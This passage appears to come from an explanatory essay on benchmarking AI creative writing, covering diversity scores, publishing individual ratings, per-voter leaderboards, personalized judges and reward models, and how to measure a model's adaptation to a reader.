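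Changing the request makes answers somewhat more varied. When Schaeffer and colleagues told the models to act as a poet known for startling imagery, the answers' embeddings spread out much further. Among answers with an identifiable idea, the share using the most common one fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, an increase that could be due to chance. The models may mostly have found new wording for ideas they already used.

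### Scoring a set

The effective number of ideas is one way to score a set of stories. If each idea i accounts for a share p_i of the stories, it is

effective number = exp(-Σ p_i ln p_i)

A set of ten stories scores 10 if every story has a different idea, but only 1.4 if nine are about a lighthouse and one is about a thief. Someone still has to decide when two stories have the same idea, and that depends on how closely they look. A description as broad as "a lonely man learns to trust people" would count a large part of literature as one idea.

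Gwern suggests tests that computers could run without human judges. In one, a model writes a story, the story is summarized in one line, and the model must then write a story unlike it. The list of forbidden stories grows until the model runs out of ideas. In another, the model chooses from a set of quotations and ideas and writes a story based on its selection. The test counts how many different selections the model makes, since an unimaginative model will keep picking the same ones.

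A benchmark that rewards only difference would give nonsense a high score, like the Creativity Index, so some of Gwern's tests include a minimum standard of quality. In one, a model repeatedly rewrites a text in different ways, and a model judge checks that each version is still acceptable.

Another approach has each reader mark every story in a set, then averages the readers' highest marks to score the set. Two copies of the safe rival story from earlier would score 3.2, while the rival and the divisive story together would score 4.1. Adding nonsense wouldn't help, because nobody would give it their highest mark. This method rewards variety only when it gives some reader a better story. It is also expensive, because everyone has to read the whole set, and it assumes that people with a choice of stories will find the one they like best.

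### Publishing more than the average

The simplest way to preserve differences in taste is to publish the individual ratings. In the Human Creativity Benchmark, Hopkins and colleagues do this for an advertising image generated by the model Flux 2 Pro. The ratings ranged from 1 to 4 for visual appeal and from 2 to 5 for usability. An average would make the image look mediocre, but a designer can see from the individual ratings that some clients might love it.

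Reporting a separate average for each question also helps. When two image models made final edits to advertisements, they got almost identical marks for following the prompt, 4.00 and 4.03, but 3.90 and 2.97 for visual appeal. A designer also needs results for each stage of the work, because no model in that benchmark led every stage in any domain.

With only five raters, a spread from 1 to 4 could come from one unreliable rating. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 ratings for each of 750 answers, enough to show whether raters split into distinct groups or simply varied. They also found that reward models and model judges matched average human ratings less well when people disagreed or when answers were similar in quality. Even an excellent judge would show part of that drop, because the noise ceiling is lower for such answers.

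A leaderboard can also publish a separate ranking for each audience. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a voting system that breaks down its results by users' level of education. Since November 2025, Arena has had one leaderboard for writing, literature and language and another for entertainment, sports and media, but these divide the results by type of request, not by type of voter. They can show which model does best at requests about fiction, but not which one suits people who like slow, melancholy fiction.

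Splitting the votes by group makes every ranking less certain. If a rating based on all the votes has a margin of error of 10 points, ratings for four equal groups will each have a margin of about 20. Splitting is worthwhile only if the groups have different tastes. Education may have little to do with whether someone likes ghost stories, and Higashi's finding that tastes in art vary continuously suggests there may be no natural groups.

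### A ranking for each voter

In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) calculated a separate ranking for each of 115 Arena users who had voted at least 25 times. The average correlation between a user's ranking and the overall one was 0.43 with Elo ratings, which change after each vote, and 0.04 with a Bradley-Terry model fitted to all of a user's votes at once. They conclude that a single leaderboard is misleading for most users.

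The second figure is poor evidence for this. Both methods used the same votes, so the gap between 0.43 and 0.04 comes from the calculation, not from people's tastes. Each user cast an average of 59 votes on 20 models, so each model appeared in only about six. With so few votes, Bradley-Terry can give an extreme rating to a model that happened to win all its contests.

Even 0.43 may not be especially low. If the models' true ratings had a standard deviation of 100 points, a person who agreed exactly with the public would show a correlation of just under 0.6 with six votes per model. Researchers could separate taste from noise by splitting each person's votes in half and ranking the models from each half. If someone's two rankings matched each other better than they matched the public's, that person would have a stable taste of their own.

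Gârbacea and colleagues did find some sign of stable differences. They predicted people's rankings from the topics and style of their requests, and their errors were 35% smaller for Elo ratings and 12% smaller for Bradley-Terry ratings than if they had predicted the average ranking for everyone. But they tested the predictions on only 18 people, and chose the model design that worked best on those same 18. As with Meta's 27 versions, picking the best of many attempts makes the result look better than it is.

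### A judge for one reader

Developers can train a judge to predict what each person will like instead of ranking models for each person. *Curiosity-Driven LLM-as-a-Judge for Personalized Creative Judgment* (Bannihatti Kumar, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) used 720 of the experts' yes-or-no answers from *Art or Artifice?* The answers cover five questions, mostly about originality, and each came with a written explanation.

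A language model first estimates an expert's answer twice, once from the story, the question and a number that identifies the expert, and once with the expert's written explanation in place of the number. The researchers call the difference between the two estimates "curiosity", because it measures how unexpected the explanation was for the model. A second model then uses this score, the story and the question to predict whether the expert said yes or no.

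With a Qwen model of 7 billion parameters, the kappa between the predictions and the experts' answers was 0.43, compared with 0.17 for a version trained in the ordinary way to give an answer and an explanation. Smaller models improved by similar amounts. All of them did better than GPT-5 on most measures, but GPT-5 had very little information about each expert's taste because it saw only one example of their judgement.

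The method may be flawed because the formula for the curiosity score includes the expert's explanation of the answer that the judge is trying to predict. An expert who writes that the theme is stale has more or less revealed the answer. The paper mentions only the story and the question when it describes how the finished judge works, but then it isn't clear how the judge gets the score without the explanation. If the explanations were available during the test, the gains are little evidence that the method would help with a story the expert hasn't read.

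The test also seems to have split the data by judgement rather than by story, so the judge had probably seen other answers about the same stories in training. The experts are identified only as numbers one to three, so the judge can learn personal tastes only if each number always refers to the same person. A convincing test would use new stories and check whether a judge trained on one expert predicts that expert better than it predicts the other two.

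Reward models can be personal too. A common approach is to learn a few scoring functions from everyone's choices and then a set of weights for each person:

score for reader u = w_u1 × f_1(story) + w_u2 × f_2(story) + ...

Suppose the first function measures pace and the second measures lyricism. A thriller scores 8 and 2, and a prose poem scores 3 and 9. A reader with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 would give the thriller 6.8 and the prose poem 4.2, while a reader with the opposite weights would give them 3.2 and 7.8. The model learns the functions from thousands of people, so it needs only a few choices from a new reader to estimate the weights. But it can learn only tastes that fit those functions. If a reader hates stories about dogs and no function detects dogs, the model will keep recommending them.

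Image generators already offer something similar. Gwern says Midjourney added a personalisation feature that helps users get away from its recognisable house style, although he calls the feature weak.

### Comparing models on how well they adapt

If every reader has a personal judge, the same story can get a different score from each one, and it is no longer obvious which of two models is better. That is a problem for a school or publisher that has to choose one model for everybody. Personal judges would also let a developer dismiss any bad result as a matter of taste.

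One reply is that adapting to a reader is itself a skill, and a benchmark can measure it. For example, 200 readers could each score the same 20 existing stories. Every model would then see each reader's scores and write a new story for that reader. For each model, readers would score the story written for them and one written for somebody else, without knowing which was which. Vessel and colleagues made a similar comparison between pictures based on a person's own life and pictures based on someone else's.

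The results for two models might look like this:

| | Story written for someone else | Story written for this reader | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 7.0 | 7.2 | 0.2 |
| Model Q | 5.0 | 6.8 | 1.8 |

Model Q adapts much better, but readers still prefer what they get from P. Ranking models by the gain alone would put Q first and reward a model for writing stories that only the intended reader could tolerate. The middle column is a better basis for ranking, and the gain helps explain the result.

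Personal scores can still be used to compare models, because every model writes for the same readers and is given the same information. Different tastes still need to be combined, because a model could average 7.2 even if a quarter of readers hated the stories it wrote for them.
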